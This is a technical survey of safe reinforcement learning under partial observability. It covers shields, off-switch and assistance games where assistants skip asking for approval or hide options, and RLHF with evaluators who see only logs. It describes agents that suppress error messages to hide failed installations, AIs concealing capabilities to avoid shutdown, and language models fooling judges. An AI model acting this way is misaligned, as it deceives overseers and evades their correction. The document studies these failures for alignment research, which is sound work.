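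*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into parts and computes a smaller shield for each. The parts are the four quadrants of the grid in two environments, Obstacle and Refuel (where a rover must not run out of fuel). In the other two, the agent has to escape a second robot (Evade) or catch it (Intercept), so each part combines a quadrant for the agent with a quadrant for the other robot. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can check moves out of it. The agent may take an action only if all the smaller shields allow it.

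| Environment | States | Time for one whole shield | States per part | Time for all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | Timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | Timed out | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The time limit was 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The researchers say that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than before, but the sizes they report show only about a fivefold increase (49,235 states against 10,368). They give no total size for one other large environment, a 16 × 16 version of Evade.

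Agents with either kind of shield never broke the safety rule. During training, 75% of runs succeeded with the combined shield and 90% with a whole one, and after training both reached 95%. Without a shield, 25% of runs succeeded during training and 40% afterwards. The violation counts for unshielded agents are identical to the 2022 counts, which covered six tasks instead of four, so they may not come from new experiments.

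The proof for the combined shield shows that no permitted sequence of actions leads to a forbidden state, but not that some action is always permitted. If the agent might be in either of two quadrants, each quadrant's shield may allow only actions that the other forbids, as in the example with the pit on the left or the right. The success rates suggest that this was rare in the tests.

### What the guarantee requires

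A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. The designers need to know which transitions are possible and which observations each state can produce, and the set of states has to be small enough for the computation. In the grid above, if the designers wrongly assumed that the robot always moves exactly one square, the shield would calculate that the robot must be in column 2 after one move east. It would then allow the move down, and the robot would fall into the pit 10% of the time.

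Researchers who build shields reply that a rough model can be enough. Carr, Junges and colleagues prove that if the rule only forbids certain states, the model may include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes every transition that does. Designers who are unsure whether a transition can happen can therefore assume that it can. If the rule also requires reaching a goal, the model must contain exactly the right transitions, though their probabilities can still be unknown.

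This caution can prevent an agent from completing its task. Suppose the designers of the small grid assume that a move east or west may also fail and leave the robot where it is, although this never happens. After its first move east, the robot might be in column 1, 2 or 3. Whatever it does next in the top row, the shield can never rule out column 3, because any move might have failed. Starting along the bottom row instead could take it past the goal into the pit. The shield therefore keeps the robot safe but never lets it reach the goal.

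A shield can also reduce performance even when the model is right. In Refuel, the shielded rover sometimes needs several attempts to reach its goal, because the shield sends it back to recharge whenever it might run out of fuel. When episodes were very short, unshielded rovers did better by taking the risk and often reached the goal in under 13 steps. The difference disappeared in longer episodes. In other tasks, shields improved performance, since an agent that doesn't crash has more time to find the goal.

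### From grids to images and text

Even the largest of these environments is tiny compared with an Atari game. A shield also needs observations that rule states out completely. In the tiger problem, the agent can hear a growl from either side wherever the tiger is, so listening never rules out a state. A shield that forbids opening the tiger's door would therefore block both doors forever, even after a hundred growls from the left. Camera images have the same problem if noise could, however rarely, make any state look like any other. Designers could ignore very unlikely observations, but then the agent would only probably be safe.

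For an agent that works with text, the best hope is probably to model only what matters for safety. A shield for a coding agent, for instance, could track whether a file has a backup ("yes", "no" or "unknown") and block deletion unless the answer is "yes". The shield would block many harmless deletions. It would also need a reliable way to tell from command output whether a backup exists, and a complete list of the actions that can delete a file, including running a script that does so.

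*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that act on 64 × 64 camera images, but it gives no hard guarantee of safety. The method uses extra information that is available only during training, such as the positions of hazards and the robot's own speed. One neural network learns to predict what happens next from the images, and a second learns to do so from the extra information. Training pushes the first network's memory state towards one computed from both sources. The networks that estimate future reward and cost also receive the extra information, but the policy never does. The method limits cost with a penalty that has an adjustable weight, as in a constrained MDP.

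The researchers compared it with SafeDreamer, a similar method without the extra information, on three tasks in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards:

| Task | Reward without extra information | Reward with it | Cost without extra information | Cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot, "hazards" | 2.54 | 14.18 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Ant robot, "ghosts" | 10.67 | 15.76 | 0.93 | 2.28 |
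| Humanoid robot, "hazards" | 0.34 | 2.09 | 10.80 | 10.56 |
| Average | 4.52 | 10.68 | 4.24 | 4.59 |

The average reward rose by 136%, though nearly two thirds of the gain came from the first task. Training took 28% longer. The average cost rose slightly, so the agents became much better at the tasks but not safer. Results from a second set of tasks, where the cost limit was 2, are inconsistent. One comparison gives an average cost of 6.0 over four tasks, while another gives costs between 0.93 and 2.01 on the same four.

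Huang and colleagues also support the method with a proof that the best value computed with access to the state is at least as high as the best value computed from beliefs. The proof is correct, but the higher value is that of an agent that can see the state, and the deployed agent cannot. They conclude that agents without the extra information underestimate risk, but this applies the same inequality to costs, while the proof assumes that the agent is maximizing the quantity.

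Extra information during training can teach an agent which images tend to mean danger and which precautions work when it is unsure. For example, the robot in the small grid might learn to go to the wall first. But once the information is gone, it still can't tell whether its first move took it to column 2 or column 3.

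## Will an AI accept shutdown when it and the human see different things?

A shield can block only the dangers its designers modelled. A person with an off switch can also react to dangers that nobody foresaw, as long as the agent doesn't disable the switch. The power-seeking theorems suggest that a capable agent with an unknown goal often has a reason to disable the switch. One proposed remedy is to build an agent that pursues the human's goals but is unsure what they are. The original argument for this remedy assumes that the human knows whether the agent's plan is good, which may be false if the agent has information the human lacks.

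### The original off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a human and a robot that both want the highest payoff for the human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- act at once and bypass the off switch, for a payoff of U;
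- propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it (U) or switches the robot off (0);
- switch itself off (0).

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. Its advantage over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either above or below 0.

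In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) discusses an example from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the original paper. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Now suppose the range is −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Asking is still better, but only slightly, since it is worth 40.5 on average and booking at once is worth 40.

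Asking Alice is much like listening in the tiger problem, except that it carries no penalty. Her preference is the hidden state, and her answer is an observation of it. If the human's decision were independent of U, waiting would amount to choosing at random between acting and shutting down, so it would never beat the better of the two.

The human's answer also has to be reliable. A robot that is certain of U will wait only for a human who never makes mistakes. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any beliefs the robot may have and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

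Neth points out that Rob might also mishear Alice. In the second version of the hotel example, asking is worth only 0.5 more than booking. If Rob confuses "yes" and "no" more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking becomes the better choice. Neth adds that some agents would not value the answer. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it.

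### The File Deletion Game

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let both sides have private information. The game has four steps:

1. Chance determines a state S, and the human and the assistant each receive an observation.
2. The assistant acts, asks the human or shuts itself down.
3. If the assistant asked, the human either allows the action or shuts the assistant down.
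4. Both receive the payoff uₐ(S) if the action went ahead and uₒ(S) if it did not.

Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each side, with the highest expected payoff. Their main example is about an assistant that has some code for deleting the human's files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the code is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The human knows only the version and the assistant knows only the code type. Not running the code gives 0, and running it gives:

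| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a human on version 1.0 refuses, because running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average. A human on version 2.0 agrees, because running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average. The expected payoff is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

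Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then has an average payoff of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. With modern code, the human refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The overall expected payoff is (1 + 2.5)/2 = 7/4, which is higher than for any other pair of policies. The whole gain over always asking comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which a human who is always asked would refuse because the code might be modern and crash the computer.

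| Assistant's plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Run everything without asking | 0.5 |
| Always ask | 1 |
| Run legacy code, ask about modern code | 1.75 |
| Always ask, and say which type of code it is | 2 |

The assistant can't use the last plan in the basic game because it can't send messages. That plan's payoff shows that the assistant bypasses the human here because it can't share what it knows.

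### More information can mean less asking

If one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make the decision alone, because it can make any choice the other could have made. This holds even if neither side knows the full state. Garber and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always ask the human if the assistant's observation adds nothing to the human's, and that some optimal pair has it never ask if the human's observation adds nothing to the assistant's. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case. An AI with much better sensors than ours may not fit the second, because people may still know things about their own preferences that the AI does not.

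An assistant that can report everything it sees to the human can always ask without any loss, but it never needs to ask if the human can report everything to it, including every relevant preference. Better ways to tell an AI what we want could therefore remove its reason to ask us.

When each side has some private information, we might expect an assistant to ask more often as the human becomes better informed. Garber and colleagues show that the opposite can happen. In their example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely:

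| Human's system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

We can compare two plans when the human sees only the first digit of the version and when the human sees all of it:

| Assistant's plan | Human sees first digit | Human sees full version |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 1 | 1.17 |
| Run type A, ask about type B | 0.83 | 1.33 |

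A human who sees only the first digit refuses everything on versions 1.0 and 1.1. If the assistant ran type A code without asking, it would gain 1 on version 1.0 and lose 2 on version 1.1, so asking is better. A human who sees the full version agrees on version 1.1, because the possible gain of 3 outweighs the possible loss of 2. The loss of 2 from type A code then happens whether or not the assistant asks, so running it without asking only adds the gain of 1 on version 1.0.

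Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask less often. In another example, the assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a program, which helps a novice programmer but may get in an expert's way. For an expert, fixing is worth −4 if there are few bugs, −1 if there are some and 2 if there are many. An assistant that can tell all three cases apart asks unless there are many bugs. If it can't tell "some" from "many", fixing in those cases is worth 0.5 on average even for an expert, so it asks only when there are few.

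A limited communication channel can have a much larger effect. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant may see one of three things, two of them rare. If it can send no messages, it always asks. With two messages, its best plan is to use them to tell the rare cases apart and to act alone in the common one, so it may ask only 2% of the time, or even less. With three, it can describe every case and goes back to always asking. Restricting what the human can say may also make the assistant ask less.

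Part of the explanation is that the assistant's question itself gives the human information. In the File Deletion Game, a human who knows the assistant's policy can infer from being asked that the code is modern. There must be another reason too, because giving the human more information can make the assistant ask less even when the human draws no such inference. These results prove that such cases exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice. Finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard, so a trained assistant may not find it.

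### When the human misreads a question

In the File Deletion Game, the human benefits when the assistant skips a question. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case in which skipping the question harms both sides. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. This is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to collapse. Only the robot can sense which is true. The operator puts the chance of a collapse at 30%, so the grab looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, while asking carries a penalty of 100.

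If the operator learns nothing from being asked, they will answer "go ahead", because 49 is positive. The robot can predict this, so it has no reason to accept the penalty for asking. It grabs the item even when it knows that the shelf will collapse.

The robot and the operator could do better by agreeing that the robot asks only when the shelf is unsafe. The operator would then know to stop the robot whenever it asks. Tong also allows for the robot's uncertainty about whether the operator minds the risk, with a probability of one half that the operator does not. The agreement still raises the expected payoff by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

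Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn from accidents, but only after the damage is done. An unsafe grab leads to a visible drop or collapse 90% of the time. A robot that consistently asks when the shelf is unsafe can correct the operator's belief after one round, which is worth the loss from asking if later rounds matter enough. In Tong's game, a shutdown cancels only the current grab. If it cancelled all future rounds too, the robot would also have to weigh the loss of those rounds.

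### Hiding information to help

An assistant that always asks for permission may still control the outcome by choosing what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies this possibility. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant share a reward function, but only the human knows exactly what it is. Off-switch games are simple examples. In the general version, both may act many times, and each may see only part of the state.

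Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effects and reward but given the human more information. In one of their examples, a human wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors. The human requests a list of available versions and picks one. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the other software on the machine, and it can hide versions from the list. The reward is 1 for a compatible version and 0 for an incompatible one. If one of four available versions is compatible, a human who picks from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time, but always succeeds if the assistant hides the other three. The optimal assistant therefore hides every incompatible version.

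The assistant interferes in this way because it can't simply tell the human which version to choose. Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies involves no such interference if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send the human everything it knows without penalty. They doubt that the second condition holds in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

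A human who knows the assistant's rule can learn more from the shortened list than from the full one, because every version left on it is compatible. If the human knows the rule and we judge the assistant's whole policy instead of each action separately, some optimal pair of human and assistant policies always avoids interference. This is a fair defence of the CUDA assistant, but real users rarely know its rule. From the list alone, they can't tell whether the assistant hid versions because they were incompatible or for some other reason.

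Emmons and colleagues identify two other motives for interference. An assistant may change the options a human sees to find out what the human prefers. It may also withhold details to help a human who makes mistakes choose better. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual states the values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. The model assumes that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. With the researchers' numbers, the human's average payoff is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

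They describe the manual as easier to misinterpret, but the calculation doesn't include its length. The manual does worse because a human who learns that the difference is only 1 picks the wrong setting 27% of the time. The result therefore depends on a particular theory of human error.

In a simulation with five products, when the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of them. The human still made the final choice, but from a single option. Counting how often an assistant asks for approval would miss this loss of control. In another example, however, the optimal assistant chooses to turn on logging before it installs some software, which reveals its own failures. Training on human feedback can instead teach a model to hide its errors.

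### When the payoffs differ

In the games of Garber and Emmons, whatever raises the assistant's expected payoff also raises the human's. A human who trusted the numbers in the File Deletion Game would therefore want the assistant to run legacy code without asking. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about. Suppose running legacy code on version 2.0 deletes the wrong files, for a payoff of −9, and the human knows this but the assistant assumes the payoff is −1. The assistant's plan now gives −0.25 on average. If it always asked, the human would refuse on both versions and get 0. Always asking is therefore 0.25 better than the assistant's plan in this case, though it is 0.75 worse when the assistant's numbers are right.

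The assistant's goal may also differ from the human's. Suppose Rob earns a commission for each booking, on top of the value to Alice. In the first version of the hotel example, Rob asks unless the commission is more than 20. In the second version, where Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, a commission of just over 5 is enough to make him stop asking. An AI can therefore have an incentive to ask despite some conflict of interest, but the more confident it is, the smaller the conflict needed to remove that incentive. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the extreme case, an agent that treats its goal as settled. It learns nothing useful from being overruled, so it treats human intervention only as an obstacle.

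A conflict of interest can also be hard to detect. In the File Deletion Game, an assistant that earned an extra 6 each time the code ran would skip the question for modern code as well as legacy code, and the human's expected payoff would fall from 1.75 to 0.5. But an assistant that shared the human's payoffs would also skip the question for legacy code, so the human could not tell the two assistants apart from a single skipped question.

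In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) give conditions under which an AI with its own payoffs can safely act alone. In their many-round game, the AI either acts or asks, and the human decides whether to check its requests. The main condition is that whenever one side changes its policy, its expected payoff changes by the same amount as a shared score, called a potential. Under a further assumption about the burden of asking, they prove that if acting alone more often benefits the AI, it does not leave the human worse off.

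An AI that benefits from acting alone when this makes the human worse off must violate at least one of these conditions. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as requirements for designing the AI's incentives, but the theorem doesn't show that a trained AI will meet them. Their model also assumes that the human and the AI both see the state.

The human may be unable to see how capable an AI is. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models people who can't tell whether a highly capable AI shares their goals, and who would shut down any AI they knew to be highly capable. If hiding its abilities has little downside and usually works, an AI gains by doing so whether or not it shares their goals. People then can't use apparent ability to tell which AIs are dangerous.

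*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead makes deference part of the agent's goal. ("Corrigible" agents let people correct them or shut them down.) The agent has five objectives: wait for the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. They are weighted so that task performance can't outweigh the safety objectives. In a single round, the agent then always waits, whatever each side knows. Always waiting would give an expected payoff of 1 in the File Deletion Game, instead of 7/4. Nayebi's version also allows messages, so the agent could truthfully report the code type and earn 2.

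Nayebi shows that waiting for approval doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because the human may approve something harmful. The proof that people benefit on average assumes that they shut the agent down whenever their information favours doing so.

The guarantee for many rounds applies only to agents that heavily discount future rewards. It requires the margin that protects against irreversible actions to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor. That margin is at most the fourth-largest weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. A reward two steps away then counts for at most about 1% of an immediate one. The theorem does not cover agents that give more weight to the distant future, which usually have more to lose from being shut down.

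## What does human feedback reward when the evaluator sees only part of the behaviour?

The off-switch games assume that the assistant already has the human's payoffs, or at least a sensible probability distribution over them. Developers usually can't write down everything people want from a language model, so they estimate it from people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an evaluator looks at two attempts at a task and picks the better one. A learning algorithm fits a reward function to many of these choices, and the agent trains on that function.

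Here the evaluator lacks information, rather than the agent. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer may not see the web pages the chatbot read, and someone who rates a coding agent may see a summary but not the thousands of lines of log behind it. Giving the agent better sensors or more memory would not help, because it may already see the whole state.

### What ideal comparisons reveal

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, start from an evaluator who sees everything. Let G(x) be the *return* of an attempt x, meaning its total discounted reward. People sometimes pick the worse of two attempts, and do so more often when the two are close. A common model of this, called Boltzmann rationality, is

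Pr(x preferred to y) = σ(β(G(x) − G(y))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and β measures how reliable the evaluator is. With β = 1, an evaluator picks the better attempt 88% of the time if the returns differ by 2, and half the time if they are equal.

The learner can also use the formula in reverse, to infer differences in return from preferences. If the evaluator prefers x to y 88% of the time, the return of x must be higher by ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. With unlimited comparisons, the learner can work out the difference between any two attempts, which fixes the return function up to an additive constant. Lang and colleagues credit this result to Skalse and colleagues. The constant changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so ideal comparisons with full observation determine the optimal policy.

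### What training optimises instead

Now suppose that the evaluator sees only O(x), the part of attempt x that shows up in a log, for instance. Several attempts may produce the same log. The evaluator has a belief B(x′ | O(x)), the probability that the attempt was really x′, and judges the log by the return they expect under that belief:

G_obs(x) = Σₓ′ B(x′ | O(x)) G(x′)

The standard algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats G_obs as the true return. Training therefore maximises J_obs(π), the expected value of G_obs, when it should maximise the true expected return, J(π). Lang and colleagues prove this for unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, meaning that the same attempt always produces the same log. Their analysis also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function.

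The evaluator's belief need not come from Bayes' rule, and in this model it does not adjust as the agent's policy changes. An ideal Bayesian evaluator who always knew the agent's exact policy would be right on average, so J_obs would equal J. That evaluator could give correct feedback on average without looking at the log. Real evaluators don't know the policy, which is why they are asked to look at its behaviour.

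### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can be wrong about an attempt in two directions:

- The *overestimation error* E⁺(x) is G_obs(x) − G(x) if the attempt looks better than it is, and 0 otherwise.
- The *underestimation error* E⁻(x) is G(x) − G_obs(x) if the attempt looks worse than it is, and 0 otherwise.

E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the average overestimation and underestimation errors over the attempts that a policy produces. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs than the reference. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return. An overjustifying agent gives the evaluator a more accurate picture but reduces the true return by doing so, like a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting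 on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem compares a policy π* that is optimal for J but not J_obs with a policy π_obs that is optimal for J_obs but not J. If observations are deterministic, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof is short. For every attempt, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, because at most one of the two errors is non-zero. Averaging gives E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) for any policy. If we write this for both policies, subtract and rearrange, we get

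[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)]

Both brackets on the right are positive, since each policy scores higher than the other on its own objective. At least one bracket on the left must therefore be positive. If the first is positive, π_obs has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, π_obs has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return, which is overjustification.

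This result follows almost directly from the definitions, because a worse policy can only score higher than a better one if the evaluator overrates it more or underrates it less. The theorem therefore holds for any belief the evaluator might have, but we can't use it to predict which failure will occur or how much it will matter. "Deceptive" also doesn't imply intent here. The definition depends only on the evaluator's errors, so an agent with no concept of an evaluator could meet it.

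A harmful policy also does not have to look better than it is. Suppose the evaluator cannot tell outcome A from B, or C from D, and considers both members of each pair equally likely. If A is worth 10 and B is worth −100, either one looks worth −45. If C is worth 4 and D is worth 2, either one looks worth 3. Training therefore selects C over A, although A is better by 6. Because C is still better than it looks, a test for exaggerated performance would not detect the error.

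### A hidden installation error

In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics drivers and then, optionally, CUDA. The evaluator sees only the log. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that suppresses error messages, so the log still shows a success but has no trace of a failure. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so these subtract a further r.

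A log that mentions the drivers but not CUDA has two explanations. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or it hid a failure, for a return of −4 − r. If the evaluator believes the second explanation with probability h, the log looks worth

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

A visible failure is worth −4. Hiding a failure therefore pays as long as 1 − h(5 + r) > −4, or

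h < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is about 83%, so an evaluator can think a silent log probably conceals a failure and still reward the agent for concealing it. With r = 20, the threshold falls to 20% because the suspected offence counts for more.

The table shows the expected returns when r = 1 and CUDA installs successfully half the time:

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value, suspicion 50% | Apparent value, suspicion 90% |
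|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

When the evaluator's suspicion is 50%, training selects the agent that suppresses errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5. At 90% suspicion, training correctly selects the agent that logs normally.

Making evaluators more suspicious doesn't solve the problem when CUDA is unlikely to install. Suppose it installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers. At 90% suspicion, stopping looks worth −4.4, because the evaluator suspects a hidden failure, while an honest attempt at CUDA is worth −2.5. Training therefore selects an attempt that will probably fail, and its only advantage is to prove that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification. At 50%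 suspicion, training again selects installing CUDA with errors suppressed. No level of suspicion makes the agent stop, because an installation with suppressed errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

In a second example, the agent installs Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so it looks the same as not trying. The agent can ask for a detailed log, but the evaluator finds these a nuisance. If NumPy has a 50% chance of installing successfully, the default installation is worth 3, the detailed one is worth 2.5, and stopping after Python is worth 1. When the evaluator thinks a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, training selects an agent that stops after Python and gets credit for a NumPy installation it never attempted. Below 30%, training selects the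 detailed log. It never selects the default installation, which is the best option, because the resulting log either matches the one from stopping or shows an error.

These examples assume Boltzmann-rational evaluators, which real people are not, but a cleverer way of choosing would not always help. Suppose outcomes A, B and C are worth 5, 0 and 10, and B and C look the same to the evaluator. Actions a and b always lead to A and B respectively, while action c leads to C 90% of the time and to A otherwise. Action c is best, averaging 9.5. But the evaluator can't tell B from C, so the learned reward gives both the same value. If that value is higher than A's, action b scores highest because it always leads to B. If it is lower, action a scores highest. If it is equal, the three actions tie, so no pattern of choices by the evaluator would make training single out c.

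### Correcting for what the evaluator saw

In the installation examples, part of the fault lies with the algorithm, which wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything. An algorithm that knew the evaluator's belief could instead look for a return function G whose average under that belief explains the choices. Lang and colleagues tested this on both examples with a simulated evaluator and r = 1. They gave the corrected algorithm the evaluator's exact belief probabilities:

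| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | Corrected RLHF | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Normal logging | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Stop | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Detailed log | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |

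Standard RLHF failed in all four cases, and the correction restored the optimal policy in three. In separate runs of standard RLHF with many values of r and the belief, the agent's behaviour changed where the theory predicted, except in four settings in the NumPy task. The experiments confirm the algebra, but they involve about seven states and an evaluator who follows the assumed model perfectly.

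The failure in the first row has a different cause from the others. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. Suppose the evaluator considers both equally likely, and the true value of each is 10. Values of 30 for a success with errors suppressed and −10 for a normal success have the same average, so a human with those preferences would give the same feedback. If the algorithm infers these values instead of the true ones, the agent learns to suppress errors even though the model of the evaluator is correct.

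Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the *ambiguity* of the return function. Two return functions produce identical feedback if the average difference between them, under the evaluator's belief, is the same for every possible log. Both must also be sums of rewards for individual states, and this requirement can remove the ambiguity altogether.

It does so in the NumPy task. The evaluator can't tell "stopped after Python" from "installed NumPy quietly", but other attempts reveal what stopping is worth:

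G(stop after Python) = G(NumPy fails after Python) − G(NumPy fails without Python) + G(do nothing)

With the numbers in the example, this is 0 − (−1) + 0 = 1. An evaluator with 90% trust judges the silent log to be worth 5.5, so the value x of the quiet installation satisfies 0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, which gives the correct value, x = 6. No such calculation works for the two kinds of CUDA success, because the evaluator can never tell an attempt with one kind from an attempt with the other.

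The theory also predicts ambiguity in the second row of the table, where the corrected algorithm found the best policy anyway. Lang and colleagues attribute this to luck. They also construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour than the uncorrected algorithm produces. A correct model of the evaluator therefore does not guarantee improvement unless the ambiguity is zero or the learner has another reason to choose a safe candidate. If the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

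### Modelling people's beliefs

For real tasks, nobody can list every possible attempt and the probability that an evaluator assigns to it, and people don't form beliefs about complete sequences of states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes the evaluator's belief using features that matter to the evaluator, such as whether a program works and whether it is secure.

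One of their examples concerns a code vulnerability that the evaluator doesn't detect. Suppose working code is worth 10 and a vulnerability subtracts 8. The evaluator spots an obvious vulnerability in one working program and rates it 2, but misses a subtle one in another and rates that program 10. A learner with access to what the evaluator noticed can infer the penalty of 8 from the first program and apply it to the second. If evaluators never noticed any vulnerability, the learner couldn't infer from their ratings how much they mind vulnerabilities.

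For this calculation, the learner must recognise the subtle vulnerability and know that the evaluator missed it. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of a large pretrained model could be used to imitate the evaluator's beliefs. They also relax the requirement for an exact belief model. Roughly, the assumed model has to be rich enough to reproduce both the evaluator's judgements and the true returns. The proposal is untested, and it relies on finding the right representations inside the model. The work on decoding beliefs from recurrent networks shows that this is difficult even for small agents.

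Evaluators' beliefs about the agent matter as well as their beliefs about the attempt. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ran a human study and found that people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affect their preferences. For example, someone who thinks a robot is clumsy may prefer that it avoid a narrow bridge that a nimble robot should cross. Dandekar and colleagues also find that telling evaluators to assume a perfect agent can lead to worse policies.

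### Evidence from language models

Experiments show that training on an evaluator's approval can make a language model's output more misleading. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, an increase of 48% over the original model. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four measured kinds of misleading language became much more common. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%, with smaller increases in unverified claims and in paltering (misleading people with true statements). These results fit the theory but don't isolate the cause, since evaluators may reward weasel words because they can't check the facts or because they like the style.

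In other cases, the evaluator sees everything the model did and still misjudges it. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on reasoning problems, using a language model as the evaluator. Accuracy rose at first, but much later in training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. The evaluator could read each full solution but did not have the right answer. This fits the same framework if we treat correctness as a hidden part of the state.

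*RLHS* (2025) studies a different problem, in which evaluators mispredict what will happen after the conversation ends. For example, a customer may be pleased with a recommendation until the product arrives. Formally, we could extend the attempt to include the delivery, so that the evaluator has seen only its first part. But the remedy is different, because no log could have shown the customer a delivery that had not happened yet. The paper instead proposes feedback in hindsight, based on simulated consequences.

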